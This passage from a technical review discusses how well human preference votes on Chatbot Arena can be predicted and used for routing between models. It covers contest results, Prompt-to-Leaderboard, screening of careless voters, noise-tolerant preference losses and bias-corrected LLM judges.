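Using only 8% of the labels lowered the score by less than one percentage point. Pooling was important to this result. With four models per prompt, the score fell from 63.4% to 59.9% when all prompts formed a single group, and to 61.8% when the models to try were chosen at random. SaveRouter pools similar prompts but estimates each model separately, so it does not assume that a whole tier of models behaves alike.

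Lai and colleagues also tested RouteLLM's matrix-factorisation method on another benchmark, RouterEval, with complete labels. The method scored 78.0%, compared with 79.5% for looking up similar prompts and 80.6% for SaveRouter with only part of the labels. It didn't match the best single model at any budget, and neither did eight of the 13 other methods with complete labels.

An Arena vote compares two of the 64 models on a prompt, or 3% of them, which is not far from the 8% condition. But each label in these tests is one model's benchmark score, whereas a vote records only which of two answers one visitor preferred. The training and test prompts also came from the same benchmarks. Routers trained on votes alone had neither advantage on MMLU and GSM8K, where they did about as well as chance or slightly worse.

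## Predictors trained on more votes: contests and Prompt-to-Leaderboard

RouteLLM trained its routers on 65,000 votes, with only the prompt as input. Entrants in two public contests had a similar number of votes, but their predictors could also use both answers. Prompt-to-Leaderboard, like RouteLLM, used only the prompt, but it trained on up to 1.5 million votes.

### The 2024 Kaggle contest

LMSYS gave entrants about 55,000 battles for training and tested their predictors on 25,000 hidden ones. For each battle, a predictor had to give the probabilities that the voter would choose A, choose B or call a tie. The predictors were ranked by log loss. A predictor that gives all three outcomes the same probability has a log loss of ln 3, or about 1.099.

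Many entrants barely beat equal guesses. According to CLIST, a site that tracks contest results, 1,231st place had a log loss of 1.09 and 119th place had 1.00, so the winning score must have been 1.00 or lower. At 1.00, a predictor gives the actual outcome a typical probability of 37%, compared with 33% for equal guesses.

Divided voters could explain this apparently poor result. If, in every battle, 55% of voters preferred one answer, 20% preferred the other and 25% called a tie, a predictor that knew these shares exactly would also score 1.00.

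The contest's scores also can't be compared directly with that of the factored tie model of Ameli and colleagues, which had a log loss of about 1.005 using only the models' names, because the contest's test was harder. Only 20.4% of the votes in Ameli and colleagues' data were ties, so predicting the overall share of each outcome every time would have scored 1.058. If about a third of the contest's votes were ties, which is common in Arena data that counts "both are bad" as a tie, the same method would have scored close to 1.10.

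### How the winner trained a small model on a large one's forecasts

Golubev's *Chatbot Arena Human Preference Predictions* describes the winning method. The winner trained models with 70 to 72 billion parameters, such as Llama 3 70B and Qwen2 72B, in five folds, which normally means training five copies that each leave out a different fifth of the data. The winner then used these models' predictions to train five copies of the much smaller Gemma 2 9B, and merged the five into one. Merging was easy because the winner had trained only a small set of added weights in each copy, called LoRA layers, and could average them.

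This technique is called distillation. The small model, or student, learns to match the large model's probabilities by minimising

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = \sum_{k} q_k \log\frac{q_k}{p_k}$$

where $k$ runs over the three outcomes, $q$ is the large model's forecast and $p$ is the student's. The sum is zero when the two forecasts are the same.

Distillation suits noisy votes because the large model's forecast draws on thousands of other battles, so one misclick hardly affects it. If a visitor votes for B by mistake, training on that vote would push the student towards B, whereas the large model might still forecast 55% for A, 20% for B and 25% for a tie. However, if voters tend to favour long answers, the large model will have learned that too, and the student will learn it from the forecasts. Golubev credits distillation with helping the winner take first place but gives no score for the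 winning entry without it.

Daoyuan Li, in *LMSYS*, describes the entry that came fourth out of 1,849 teams. It also used Gemma 2 9B. Li's team added 33,000 votes from other data, trained a first predictor, and used it to label 30,000 pairs of answers from the UltraFeedback data set. They then trained a new predictor on all the data, more than 100,000 pairs. Li doesn't report how much each addition helped.

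The team also set some forecasts by hand after looking at the training votes. If one answer was empty, they forecast 88% for the other answer, 8% for a tie and 4% for the empty one. If the two answers were identical, they forecast 88% for a tie and 6% for each side. Li explains that the labels contain noise and that log loss penalizes extreme forecasts.

These numbers roughly indicate how many votes are careless. If they match what voters did, 12% of voters picked a winner between two identical texts. A random click on one of Arena's four buttons picks a winner half the time, so about 24% of those votes would have been random. By the same reasoning, the 4% for empty answers implies about 16%. The comparison of voters with experts gave 18% to 27%. The agreement is encouraging but not very strong evidence. The team may have rounded its forecasts for safety, and a visitor who sees two identical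 answers has no reason to choose a button carefully.

Another team's notes, *This Repo is for Kaggle*, describe a milder correction, dividing the predictor's log-odds by 1.03, which lowers a 90% forecast to 89.4%. If 1.03 was the best setting, the predictor was only slightly overconfident.

### The 2025 multilingual contest

WSDM, an academic conference on web search and data mining, held a second contest with LMSYS and Kaggle from November 2024 to February 2025. The organisers wanted automatic raters that would agree with people in many languages. Entrants had to predict the winner of each battle, could not predict a tie, and were ranked by accuracy.

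In mid-January, about three weeks before the deadline, the leader had an accuracy of 70.9%, according to ohmatheus (2024) in *Kaggle_WSDMCup_Multilingual_Chatbot_Arena*. The entry that ohmatheus describes, another version of Gemma 2 9B, was near the bottom of the top 100 with 68.8%, only about two percentage points behind the leader. Its training data included 33,000 battles from the earlier contest, and ohmatheus notes that these improved the result.

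### How much of the error could be noise

The leader got 29% of battles wrong. Experts who rejudged Arena battles agreed with each other roughly 80–90% of the time, and about 10% of votes seemed to be mistakes. We can use these figures to estimate the highest accuracy any predictor could have reached.

Suppose two careful voters agree on 80% of battles. If opinion splits 89–11 on every battle, a perfect predictor would match 89% of careful votes. If voters instead agree completely on 60% of battles and split evenly on the rest, a perfect predictor would match 80%. Flipping one vote in ten lowers these figures to 81% and 74%. So 19 to 26 of the leader's 29 points of error would have been unavoidable, leaving 3 to 10 points that a better predictor could have gained.

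The answer depends heavily on how often careful voters agree. They probably agree less often on matches that are closer than those in the expert comparison. If they agree only 70% of the time, the ceiling is at most 75%, and the leader may have been close to it.

We can't tell from the contests which estimate is right. Each test battle has only one vote, so a wrong forecast looks the same whether the predictor missed something or the voter misclicked. Similar scores among the leading entrants are weak evidence of a ceiling, because those entrants trained similar models on similar data and could all have missed the same things. Several independent votes on even a few thousand of the test battles would have shown how far the predictors were from the ceiling.

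### Accuracy since the contests

Published accuracy on Arena votes has stayed close to the contest results. Wizwand, a site that collects benchmark results, lists 72.2% as the best accuracy on one set of Arena test votes and 68.1% for LLM judges on another. These figures are rough, since dropping ties or choosing closer matches could easily change accuracy by a few points.

Reward models usually do much better on curated tests. The one in *Beyond Binary Preferences* scored 84.3% on RewardBench, where pairs are chosen so that one answer is clearly better. The contest leader scored 13 points lower on Arena votes, despite having far more training data. That gap is probably due more to differences between the tests than between the predictors, so a high RewardBench score doesn't show that a reward model can predict Arena visitors' choices.

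Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026), in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, took a different approach to the same task, fitting a statistical model with only 200 parameters to 115,396 English battles from 2024 and 2025. Its inputs are the two models' names, a short numerical summary of the prompt, 13 features of each answer's style (such as length and tables), and an LLM judge's score from 0 to 10 for factual accuracy.

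On 12,921 held-out battles, the average log loss was 0.917, about 0.09 better than the score of about 1.01 from forecasting the overall vote shares every time. The 119th-placed Kaggle entry improved on assigning every outcome equal probability by about 0.10. A few measured features gained about as much as that entry did, though the two tests treat ties differently and come from different periods.

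The fitted preferences also suggest why votes are hard to predict. If two answers were otherwise alike, an average user would choose one with a perfect accuracy score over one scored 7 only 57% of the time. For a 7 against a 3, the figure is 73%. An answer one standard deviation longer than the other wins 60% of the time. The LLM judge's mistakes probably make accuracy look less important than it is, but in many battles one answer still seems to have only small advantages over the other, which many voters ignore.

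Average win rates are easier to predict than individual votes. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) compared two versions of Google's Gemma on 900 Arena prompts and reports that fine-tuning an LLM judge brought its predicted win rates closer to those from human votes. With 900 votes, though, the human win rate has a standard error of about 1.7 percentage points.

### How Prompt-to-Leaderboard shares votes between prompts

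Prompt-to-Leaderboard scores every model from the prompt alone. Frick and colleagues trained it to minimise the summed log loss

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P_\theta(\text{vote}_i \mid z_i, A_i, B_i)$$

where $z_i$ is the prompt of battle $i$, and $A_i$ and $B_i$ are the two models. Each vote trains the network once.

The last layer of the network shows how a vote on one prompt affects the forecast for another. The network turns a prompt into a list of features $\phi(z)$, and model $m$'s score is $w_m \cdot \phi(z)$, where $w_m$ is a list of weights for that model. Suppose A beats B on prompt $z$, and the network had given A a probability $p$ of winning. One training step of size $s$ on the last layer changes A's score on any other prompt $z'$ by

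$$s\,(1-p)\;\phi(z)\cdot\phi(z')$$

and B's score by the same amount in the other direction. The product $\phi(z)\cdot\phi(z')$ is large when the two prompts have similar features. If it is 0.9 for another SQL question and 0.1 for a request for a sonnet, the vote counts nine times as much towards the SQL question.

RouteLLM's similarity-weighted ranking also gives more weight to similar prompts, but its measure of similarity is fixed in advance. Prompt-to-Leaderboard trains the features too, so the network can learn which differences between prompts matter for predicting votes.

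Mistaken votes affect predictions for similar prompts in the same way. If visitors often miss the same kind of error in SQL queries, the network will learn to favour the models that make that error.

The full training set of 1.5 million votes should contain about 9,000 on SQL. A stable ranking takes 3,000 to 5,000, so these votes could have supported an SQL leaderboard without a neural network. Sharing votes between topics is more useful for narrower ones, such as joining SQL tables, and for prompts that fit no obvious category.

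The network can also build a leaderboard for a collection of prompts. It forecasts the results of battles on each prompt, and a Bradley–Terry model then finds the set of scores that best fits all the forecasts. For Chinese prompts and for maths prompts, 100 to 250 prompts were enough to come close to the leaderboard from actual votes. A company could therefore rank models on its own requests without collecting any votes. But Chinese and maths prompts are common on Arena, so the method may work less well on specialised requests.

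### Using ties and "both are bad"

Nearly a third of the votes that Fradkin and colleagues studied had no winner: 17% were ties and 15% were votes that both answers were bad. Frick and colleagues used these votes to train some versions of their network.

In Prompt-to-Leaderboard, the network sets the tie threshold of the Rao–Kupper model separately for each prompt, so it can learn that "hi" produces more ties than a request for a poem. For any one prompt, though, the threshold is the same for every pair of models.

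For "both are bad", they added an imaginary bad model with a fixed score of zero. Let $\varphi_A = e^{\theta(z)_A}$ and $\varphi_B = e^{\theta(z)_B}$, and let $\lambda \ge 1$ be the tie parameter for the prompt. Then

$$P(A \text{ wins}) = \frac{\varphi_A}{\varphi_A + \lambda\varphi_B + 1}, \qquad P(\text{both bad}) = \frac{1}{1 + \varphi_A + \varphi_B}$$

The formula for B is the same as the one for A with the two models' $\varphi$ values swapped, and an ordinary tie gets the remaining probability. With $\lambda = 1.5$, two models with $\varphi = 4$ each win 36% of the time, tie 16% of the time and are both voted bad 11% of the time. If both have $\varphi = 1$, the share of "both bad" votes rises to 33%.

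With the imaginary model as a fixed reference point, a score also shows how likely a model is to give an acceptable answer, which is useful to know before sending it a difficult prompt.

### Results on held-out votes

Frick and colleagues trained six networks with 135 million to 7 billion parameters and tested them on 41,507 held-out votes. All six predicted the votes much better than the ordinary leaderboard. The best network's improvement over the leaderboard was several times the leaderboard's improvement over a coin flip. Log loss fell as the networks were trained on more votes, and larger networks generally did better.

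That ratio is large partly because the held-out votes cover 34 widely used models, many of them strong, and a leaderboard helps little in predicting votes between evenly matched models. The same 34 models also had plenty of training votes, so the result provides little evidence of how well the method works for the other 96 models, where a shortage of votes should hurt most.

Repeated prompts could also have helped. Frick and colleagues don't report removing them, so a network may have seen some test prompts during training, with votes on other pairs of models.

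The falling loss does show that smaller training sets had left something to learn. For a power law, which is how Frick and colleagues describe the improvement, the loss after $n$ votes usually has the form

$$L(n) = L_\infty + c\,n^{-\alpha}$$

where $c$ and $\alpha$ are positive constants. More votes shrink the second term but not $L_\infty$, which includes careless voting, disagreement, and everything about the answers that the prompt doesn't reveal. Frick and colleagues give no estimate of $L_\infty$, so it's unclear how much more votes could still help.

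### The router on the live site

In January 2025, Frick and colleagues entered four versions of the network on Arena as if each were a chatbot. For each prompt, the network picked the highest-scoring of 34 models and returned that model's answer. The four versions received 8,616 votes in total. The version with 1.5 billion parameters topped the leaderboard with a score of 1,389, compared with 1,364 for the best single model, Gemini-Exp-1206.

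A 25-point lead means a 54% chance of winning, and part of the lead is probably luck. If the four versions received equal numbers of votes, each score has a standard error of about 7.5 points. The top scorer of four equally good versions would then be rated about 8 points too high on average. Frick and colleagues also think chance explains why this version beat the larger ones. But all four scored higher than Gemini-Exp-1206, so their advantage over it is probably real.

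Routing helped more where single models were weak. Frick and colleagues compared each system's score in its worst prompt category, and the best router led the best single model by 51 points, which means a 57% chance of winning. The 7-billion-parameter version sent many maths prompts to OpenAI's o1 and many creative ones to Gemini-Exp-1206. It also chose different models within each category, so its choices depended on more than the subject.

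The live test is a fair check on predicting Arena votes. It can't show whether the answers were better by any other standard, because the same kind of visitors supplied the training and test votes. A router that had learned which model's style those visitors like on each type of prompt would also do well.

Frick and colleagues also tested routing on a budget. Let $\pi_b$ be the probability of choosing model $b$, $c_b$ its average cost, and $W_b$ its forecast win rate on the prompt against a typical opponent. The router maximises $\sum_b \pi_b W_b$ while keeping $\sum_b \pi_b c_b$ within the budget. If a cheap model costs 1 and wins 40% of the time, an expensive one costs 10 and wins 60%, and the budget is 4, the router uses the expensive model for a third of calls and wins about 47% of the time. Choosing among seven models, the router scored higher on Arena than single models of similar cost.

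In Frick and colleagues' formulation, the budget applies to each prompt separately, so money saved on an easy prompt can't pay for a better model on a hard one. Much of a router's value should come from shifting money between prompts in this way, which RouteLLM's threshold allows.

### Questions with right answers

Frick and colleagues tested whether the network had learned more than visitors' tastes by using it to choose models for LiveBench, a set of 1,000 questions whose answers a program can check. These questions are out-of-distribution for a network trained on Arena prompts. They used a smaller pool of models this time, without o1 and Gemini-Exp-1206.

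| Model or router | LiveBench score |
|---|---|
| Router, 7 billion parameters | 59.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024 | 59.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024 | 59.0 |
| Router, 1.5 billion | 58.4 |
| Router, 3 billion | 57.8 |
| Router, 0.5 billion | 57.0 |
| Router, 135 million | 56.2 |
| Router, 360 million | 54.9 |
| Athene-V2-Chat | 53.4 |
| ChatGPT-4o, November 2024 | 49.4 |

The largest router beat Claude 3.5 Sonnet by only 0.1 points, a lead that could easily be chance. The smaller routers scored below both versions of Claude, although Frick and colleagues write that even far smaller networks match or exceed the top single models.

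ChatGPT-4o was among Arena's top models but scored only 49.4 here. Someone who trusted Arena's overall ranking might have sent it every question. The six routers also learned from Arena votes, and all of them did much better. Votes on maths and coding prompts apparently contain useful information about which models get things right that is lost in an average over all prompts.

Picking the best model for each of LiveBench's six categories, with the results already known, would have scored 60.5. The 7-billion-parameter router came within about a point of that, but a router that could also tell which model would do best on each question should be able to beat 60.5.

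### What the extra votes can explain

Prompt-to-Leaderboard worked far better than the RouteLLM routers trained on votes alone. It had 23 times as many votes, but other things changed too.

| | RouteLLM, votes alone | Prompt-to-Leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| Training votes | 65,000 | Up to 1.5 million |
| Models in the data | 64 | 130 |
| Average votes per pair | 32 | 179 |
| SQL votes, at 0.6% of prompts | 390 | 9,000 |
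| What the network scores | Two tiers of models | Every model separately |
| Choice when routing | One strong model or one weak one | Up to 34 models |
| Tests | Fixed benchmarks | Held-out votes, live votes, LiveBench |

The closest comparison is between the smallest networks. RouteLLM's BERT router had about 110 million parameters and did worse than random routing on MT Bench. The smallest version of Prompt-to-Leaderboard, with 135 million, predicted votes better than the ordinary leaderboard and scored higher on LiveBench than every individual model except the two versions of Claude. This is consistent with BERT having had too few votes for its size. But the newer network started from a 2024 language model and BERT from a 2018 one, and the two faced different tests, so the gap can't be attributed to the number of votes alone.

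Frick and colleagues' learning curves are better evidence that the number of votes matters, because the network and the test stay the same while the number of votes grows. But the curves don't show why the extra votes help. Adding votes provides more battles for each pair of models and each kind of prompt, and it also averages out more of the random mistakes. Separating these effects would take training sets of equal size that differed in only one of these respects.

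### What a prompt can't reveal

Some of the information that decides a vote doesn't exist when a router makes its choice. Fradkin and colleagues estimated how much this information matters by simulating routers that chose among ten models. They collected answers to 4,916 Arena prompts and used their fitted preferences to calculate how often simulated users would prefer each router's choice to Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best single model. The table gives results for prompts and users that were not used to build the routers.

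| What the router knows | Win rate against Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|
| The prompt | 50% |
| 40 of the user's past choices | 53% |
| The prompt and 40 past choices | 54% |
| The prompt and all ten answers | 53% |
| The prompt, all ten answers and the user's exact tastes | 65% |

A router given only the prompt gained nothing, partly because a model's answers to the same prompt vary. Fradkin and colleagues found that this variation was about as large as the advantage a router gets from matching a model to a prompt. On the full set of prompts, choosing the best of ten answers from Gemini had a win rate of 56%, compared with 54% for choosing the best of one answer from each of the ten models. More votes could improve a router's estimate of how well a model usually answers a prompt, but they would not help it predict how far the next answer will differ from that.

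The live Prompt-to-Leaderboard router did better, with a win rate of about 54% using only the prompt. It was trained on over ten times as many votes and could choose among 34 models, and perhaps none of them was as dominant as Gemini 2.5 Pro was in the simulation. Fradkin and colleagues' router was also less direct because it predicted the features of each model's answer and then estimated how much users would like those features.

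The jump to 65% suggests that differences between users matter more than differences between prompts. For example, the average user slightly prefers an answer with a table, but an estimated 42% of users prefer one without. Neither the contest entries nor Prompt-to-Leaderboard was given the voter's identity, so they could only predict the average user's preference.

A real website would probably achieve less than the 65%, because that figure assumes perfect knowledge of each user's tastes and comes from simulated choices rather than real votes. Fradkin and colleagues also treated every battle as coming from a different person. If the same visitor likes tables one day and dislikes them the next, their method counts the change as a difference between people, and knowing the visitor's history would help less than the simulation implies.

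## Tests of screening, weighting and noise-tolerant training

The most direct remedy for careless votes is to identify the people who cast them and exclude their votes. Arena blocks bots with services from Cloudflare and Google, and LMSYS has published a statistical test to detect unusual human visitors.

### Comparing a visitor with earlier voters

LMSYS's test measures how surprising each vote is, given all earlier votes on the same two models. Call the models C and D, in a fixed order. A vote for D gets a p-value roughly equal to the share of earlier votes that went to D, while a vote for C gets a p-value of 1. After $j$ votes, the test adds up the surprise:

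$$M_j = -2\sum_{i=1}^{j} \ln p_i$$

The check flags a visitor if the total exceeds a threshold that someone who votes like everyone else would rarely reach. LMSYS runs it at five random points in a visitor's first 100 votes, so that a manipulator can't prepare for it.

After 50 votes, the threshold under the stricter of LMSYS's two settings is about 131, or 2.6 per vote. If D wins only 5% of the time, each vote for D adds 6.0 to a visitor's score. A visitor who clicks at random then gains 3.0 per vote on average and will probably cross the threshold, while an ordinary voter gains 0.3. When the two models are evenly matched, both visitors gain 0.7 per vote, so the test can't detect random clicking from close matches, and Arena has many of them. The published formula also doesn't count surprising votes for C, so a random clicker can go undetected if the weaker model is often listed first.

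LMSYS tried the test on 25 visitors whose prompts were plainly repetitive or meaningless, such as "hi" a hundred times, and 25 normal ones. At the stricter setting, the results were:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Known bad visitors | 13 | 12 |
| Normal visitors | 1 | 24 |

LMSYS describes this as a true positive rate of 90% and a true negative rate of 60–70%. Those figures are really the share of flagged visitors who were bad (13 of 14) and the share of unflagged visitors who were normal (24 of 36). By the usual definitions, the true positive rate was 52% (the share of bad visitors the test flagged) and the true negative rate was 96% (the share of normal visitors it did not flag).

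The difference matters because half of the visitors in this sample were bad. If only 5% of a site's visitors were bad, only about 40% of those flagged by the same test would be bad. Because only 25 normal visitors were tested, the true false-alarm rate could be anywhere from nearly zero to about 20%.

LMSYS found that the bad visitors it missed behaved oddly only some of the time. A bigger obstacle is that most people vote too rarely for any such test to work. The normal visitors in the sample had each cast at least 50 votes, but the average Arena user had cast 2.7 by January 2024. On a similar site described in Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), about 60% of users took part in three battles or fewer, and 95% took part in fewer than 20.

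The test could also remove honest minority opinions. It compares a vote with all earlier votes on the same pair of models, whatever the prompt. Someone who writes in Arabic and prefers a model that does well in Arabic but poorly in English would keep voting against the majority and could look like a saboteur.

### Reading times and attention checks

Screening is less likely to discard votes that reflect minority tastes when it ignores which answer the person chose. In RSI Arena, Huang and colleagues screened votes mainly by reading time, and accepted 77% in the first stage and 91% in the second.

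Both stages also included attention checks, battles with one off-topic answer, mixed in among the ordinary battles. Voters passed 100 of 102 checks in the first stage and 161 of 167 in the second. If a random click on one of the four buttons passes a quarter of the time, these results imply that only about 3% of votes in the first stage and 5% in the second were random.

That is far below the 23% of first-stage votes that Huang and colleagues rejected. Perhaps the attention checks were too easy, since a voter can spot an off-topic answer while skimming but miss a subtle error. Or perhaps the screening removed some good votes, such as those from people who stopped reading after seeing a fatal mistake in the first line. Having experts judge a sample of the rejected battles would help settle this.

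Even among the accepted votes, the longer answer won 72% of the battles that had a winner. Reading-time checks can remove voters who don't read the answers, but they can't correct a habit of favouring longer ones. The checks probably also reject more votes on long answers, which leaves those battles with fewer votes.

Scale AI tries to prevent bad votes rather than find them later. It admits only verified users and allows each one account, which makes it harder for one person to vote under many names. It also lets users skip a comparison before they see the answers, so those in a hurry have an alternative to clicking at random.

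None of this screening adds votes where they are scarce, and removing bad voters leaves in the trivial prompts that good voters submit. Arena reduces the number of repeated greetings in a separate step.

### Estimating reliability without a second opinion

Judging a voter's reliability normally requires another opinion on the same two answers, and Arena's data don't include one. In *Users as Annotators*, Cai and Li (2025) avoid this requirement by comparing a stronger model with a weaker one. Attentive users should usually prefer the stronger model, while users who click at random should pick it half the time.

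Let $\mu$ be the share of battles in which an attentive user prefers the stronger model, and let $a$ be the user's attentiveness, meaning the share of votes that aren't coin flips. Then

$$P(\text{vote for the stronger model}) = \tfrac12 + a\left(\mu - \tfrac12\right)$$

If $\mu$ is 0.9 and a user picks the stronger model 70% of the time, that user's $a$ is 0.5. The formula is the same as the earlier flip formula, except that each user has a separate flip rate, $(1-a)/2$.

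One user's votes give only a rough estimate. With 50 votes, the 95% interval in this example runs from about 0.2 to 0.8. Cai and Li therefore pool information across users:

1. Start with a guess about how attentiveness varies across all users.
2. Combine that guess with each user's votes to estimate the user's attentiveness.
3. Revise the guess to fit the estimates, and repeat until it settles.
4. Rank the users and train only on votes from the most attentive.

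The method's main assumption is that $\mu$ is known and the same for everyone. Without it, the votes are ambiguous, because a user who picks the stronger model 60% of the time could be fully attentive with $\mu = 0.6$, or could be voting at random 80% of the time with $\mu = 1$. Cai and Li suggest estimating $\mu$ from a few dozen battles judged by experts, and grouping users who ask about similar subjects. The basic method also assumes that each user is equally attentive on every prompt, although Cai and Li acknowledge that people may read long answers less carefully.

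Cai and Li tested the method on simulated users. When a user was attentive, a reward model chose the better answer; otherwise, a coin flip decided the vote. They trained chatbots by DPO on either all the votes or only those from the top 80% of users, then used the same reward model to compare each chatbot with its version before DPO. Across eight comparisons, filtering raised the win rate by one to eight percentage points, about four on average.

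They also varied the gap between the two models that wrote the answers:

| Attentive users prefer the stronger model | Win rate, all votes | Win rate, filtered by estimated attentiveness | Win rate, filtered by true attentiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% of the time | 58% | 64% | 67% |
| 74% | 60% | 64% | 67% |
| 50% | 59% | 59% | 67% |

Filtering didn't help when the two models were equally good, because attentive and careless users both split their votes evenly. LMSYS's test has the same problem when the models are close in quality.

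In one of the simulations, 80% of users had an attentiveness of 0.98 and the rest had 0.2. By the earlier formula for flipped votes, filtering out the less attentive group would at best help separate two closely matched models about as much as collecting 13% more votes. The gain would be larger on a site with more careless users.

The simulated users differed in attentiveness but not in taste. A real user who reads every word but likes short answers might prefer the stronger model only 60% of the time, while other attentive users prefer it 90% of the time. The method would give this user an attentiveness of 0.25 and probably discard their votes.

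Liu and colleagues take a similar approach with many models at once. Their am-ELO method multiplies the difference between two models' scores by the annotator's ability, $\theta$:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\theta(R_A-R_B)}}$$

A larger $\theta$ means the annotator's votes follow the ranking more closely. A clearly negative $\theta$ means the annotator consistently votes for lower-rated models, because of either sabotage or unusual taste. Liu and colleagues suggest that a negative $\theta$ may indicate inconsistent or arbitrary voting, but random voting should give a $\theta$ near zero. When $\theta$ is negative, the fit counts the annotator's vote for B as evidence for A, which is worse for a sincere minority than being left out.

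Both methods require data on which votes came from the same person. Outside researchers can therefore apply them only to releases that link each voter's votes, such as the 33,000 Arena conversations that LMSYS released in 2023 with anonymous voter IDs.

### Losses that allow for flipped votes

A training method can allow for a certain share of wrong votes even if nobody knows which voters are careless. *PORT* (2026) describes three families of such methods for DPO. One softens the labels, another filters out suspect pairs, and the third gives suspect pairs less weight.

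The most exact version assumes a known flip rate. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the formula for DPO, and it works equally well with the log loss of a preference predictor:

$$\tilde\ell(h,p) = \frac{(1-\eta)\,\ell(h,p) - \eta\,\ell(1-h,p)}{1-2\eta}$$

The formula subtracts the part of the loss that flipped votes should contribute on average. Take the earlier pair for which 75% of careful voters prefer A, one vote in ten flips, and the site records 70%. If a predictor forecasts 75%, a recorded vote for A costs 0.150 and a vote for B costs 1.524. The average over the recorded votes is

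$$0.7 \times 0.150 + 0.3 \times 1.524 = 0.562$$

which is exactly the log loss that the predictor would have on careful votes. A forecast of 70% scores 0.568, so the corrected loss favours the right answer, whereas ordinary log loss on the recorded votes favoured 70%.

The correction removes a bias but can't restore lost information. In this example, it makes the difference between the two possible losses 1.25 times as large, which multiplies the variance by 1.56. Flips at this rate multiply the number of votes needed by the same factor.

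The corrected loss also has a problem with Arena's data, where most prompts have a single vote. For a vote for A, the loss falls without limit as the forecast for A approaches 100%, so a large network that memorises individual votes could reach a very low training loss while making absurdly confident forecasts. Stopping training early or penalising extreme forecasts would help.

Softening the labels moves forecasts in the opposite direction, toward 50%. It treats each vote for A as, say, 90% for A and 10% for B, so the best forecast for the same pair drops from 70% to 66%. This can keep a network from becoming overconfident, but it moves the forecast further from what careful voters think.

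Choosing the flip rate is the hardest part. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* suggests that 5% to 20% covers most real annotation, while *ROPO* cites studies that put the noise at 20% to 40%. The higher estimates may count disagreement as noise. If 70% of careful voters prefer A and a developer sets the flip rate to 30%, the corrected forecast becomes 100% for A and leaves out the minority's preference.

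### ROPO and later methods

*ROPO* introduced a method in 2024 that doesn't need the flip rate. Ordinary DPO learns most from the pairs whose labels most contradict the model's current ranking of the answers, and these labels are often wrong. ROPO reduces the influence of these pairs, drops the 20% of pairs with the highest loss, and has the model write new answers to the prompts from the dropped pairs.

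For each training method, the table shows how often GPT-4 preferred Mistral-7B's answers to reference answers. The columns give the share of labels flipped at random before training.

| Method | Chat, 0% | Chat, 20% | Chat, 40% | Summaries, 0% | Summaries, 20% | Summaries, 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 90.6% | 86.2% | 82.7% | 63.0% | 56.8% | 49.6% |
| Correction for a set flip rate | 87.0% | 84.5% | 83.2% | 62.4% | 54.4% | 52.6% |
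| Softened labels | 76.3% | 63.6% | 58.9% | 59.4% | 56.6% | 49.4% |
| ROPO | 91.1% | 88.6% | 87.7% | 79.0% | 77.8% | 75.8% |

The correction for a set flip rate beat ordinary DPO only when 40% of labels were flipped. ROPO did best throughout, but part of its lead may come from the newly written answers. Without those answers, ROPO scored slightly below ordinary DPO on the chat data with no added flips (89.4%) and well above it with 40% of labels flipped (88.1%). So the parts of ROPO that deal with noise clearly helped against artificial flips but not on the original chat labels.

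A language model produced those chat labels, while people produced the summary labels. On the summary data, ROPO led by 16 points even without added label flips. *ROPO* interprets this as evidence that the original labels were noisy, but it reports results without the new answers only for the chat data.

A preference predictor trained with ROPO's loss would make poor forecasts. The loss combines ordinary log loss with a second term that has 14 times the weight. The second term alone would train the predictor to forecast 100% for whichever response has a majority. With the combined loss, if 70% of recorded votes favor a response, the forecast is about 95%. Its log loss on those votes is 0.94, worse than always forecasting 50%. *ROPO* keeps some ordinary loss partly to avoid discriminating against minorities, and warns that filtering can discard important prompts because their labels are wrong.

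Filtering by another model's scores is risky for a similar reason. *PORT* describes a method that removes pairs whose answers a reward model scores about equally. Many of these will be pairs that people disagree on, so the remaining data would give a predictor too few examples of an even split.

Later methods relax the assumption that every vote is equally likely to flip. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) extends the theory to flip rates that depend on the label, and *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) proposes a loss for flips that depend on the individual case. The second is closer to how people vote, since they probably make more mistakes when the answers are long or similar to each other.

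Most tests of noise-tolerant training, like ROPO's, add random flips to existing labels. This favours methods designed for random flips and shows little about how they handle habits that voters share, such as a preference for length. The Kaggle winner used distillation, a form of noise-tolerant training, on real Arena votes, but the effect of distillation alone is unknown. A fairer test would train models on ordinary votes and measure log loss on battles that several careful people had judged.

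### Correcting an LLM judge with human votes

Noise-tolerant losses don't add votes to sparse data. An LLM judge can label millions of battles cheaply, but its preferences differ from people's, and labelling more battles won't remove any systematic bias it has. *JudgeArena* (2026) describes replacing the human votes on 2,000 battles from LMArena's 2025 release with a judge's verdicts and comparing the resulting scores with those from the human votes.

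Boyeau, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *AutoEval Done Right*, use a small set of human votes to measure the judge's bias and subtract it. Suppose that $n$ battles have both a human vote $Y$ and a judge's verdict $\hat Y$, and that $N$ more have only the judge's verdict. Each is 1 for model A and 0 for model B. The estimated win rate for A is

$$\hat p = \frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat Y^{\text{judge only}}_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(Y_i - \lambda \hat Y_i\right)$$

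where $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets how much to rely on the judge. Suppose the judge prefers A in 70% of 10,000 battles. On 500 others, it prefers A 68% of the time and people prefer A 60% of the time. With $\lambda = 1$, the estimate is 70% minus the judge's 8-point bias, or 62%. Boyeau and colleagues apply the same idea to Bradley–Terry scores by correcting the loss instead of the win rate. They choose $\lambda$ from the data, so a useless judge gets a weight near zero.

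They tested this on 16,000 Arena votes covering 20 models, using only a few of the votes and comparing the results with scores from the full set. With GPT-4o mini as the judge, the correction helped as much as adding 20% to 25% more human votes. Across all the judges they tried, the gain ranged from 20% to 35%.

The gain is small because the judge often disagrees with individual voters. With unlimited judge labels and the best $\lambda$, each human vote is worth $1/(1-\rho^2)$ votes without the judge, where $\rho$ is the correlation between verdicts and votes. If people and the judge each choose A about half the time, $\rho$ is twice their agreement rate minus one. The gain is then 19% at 70% agreement, which is close to the result with GPT-4o mini, and 56% at 80% agreement.

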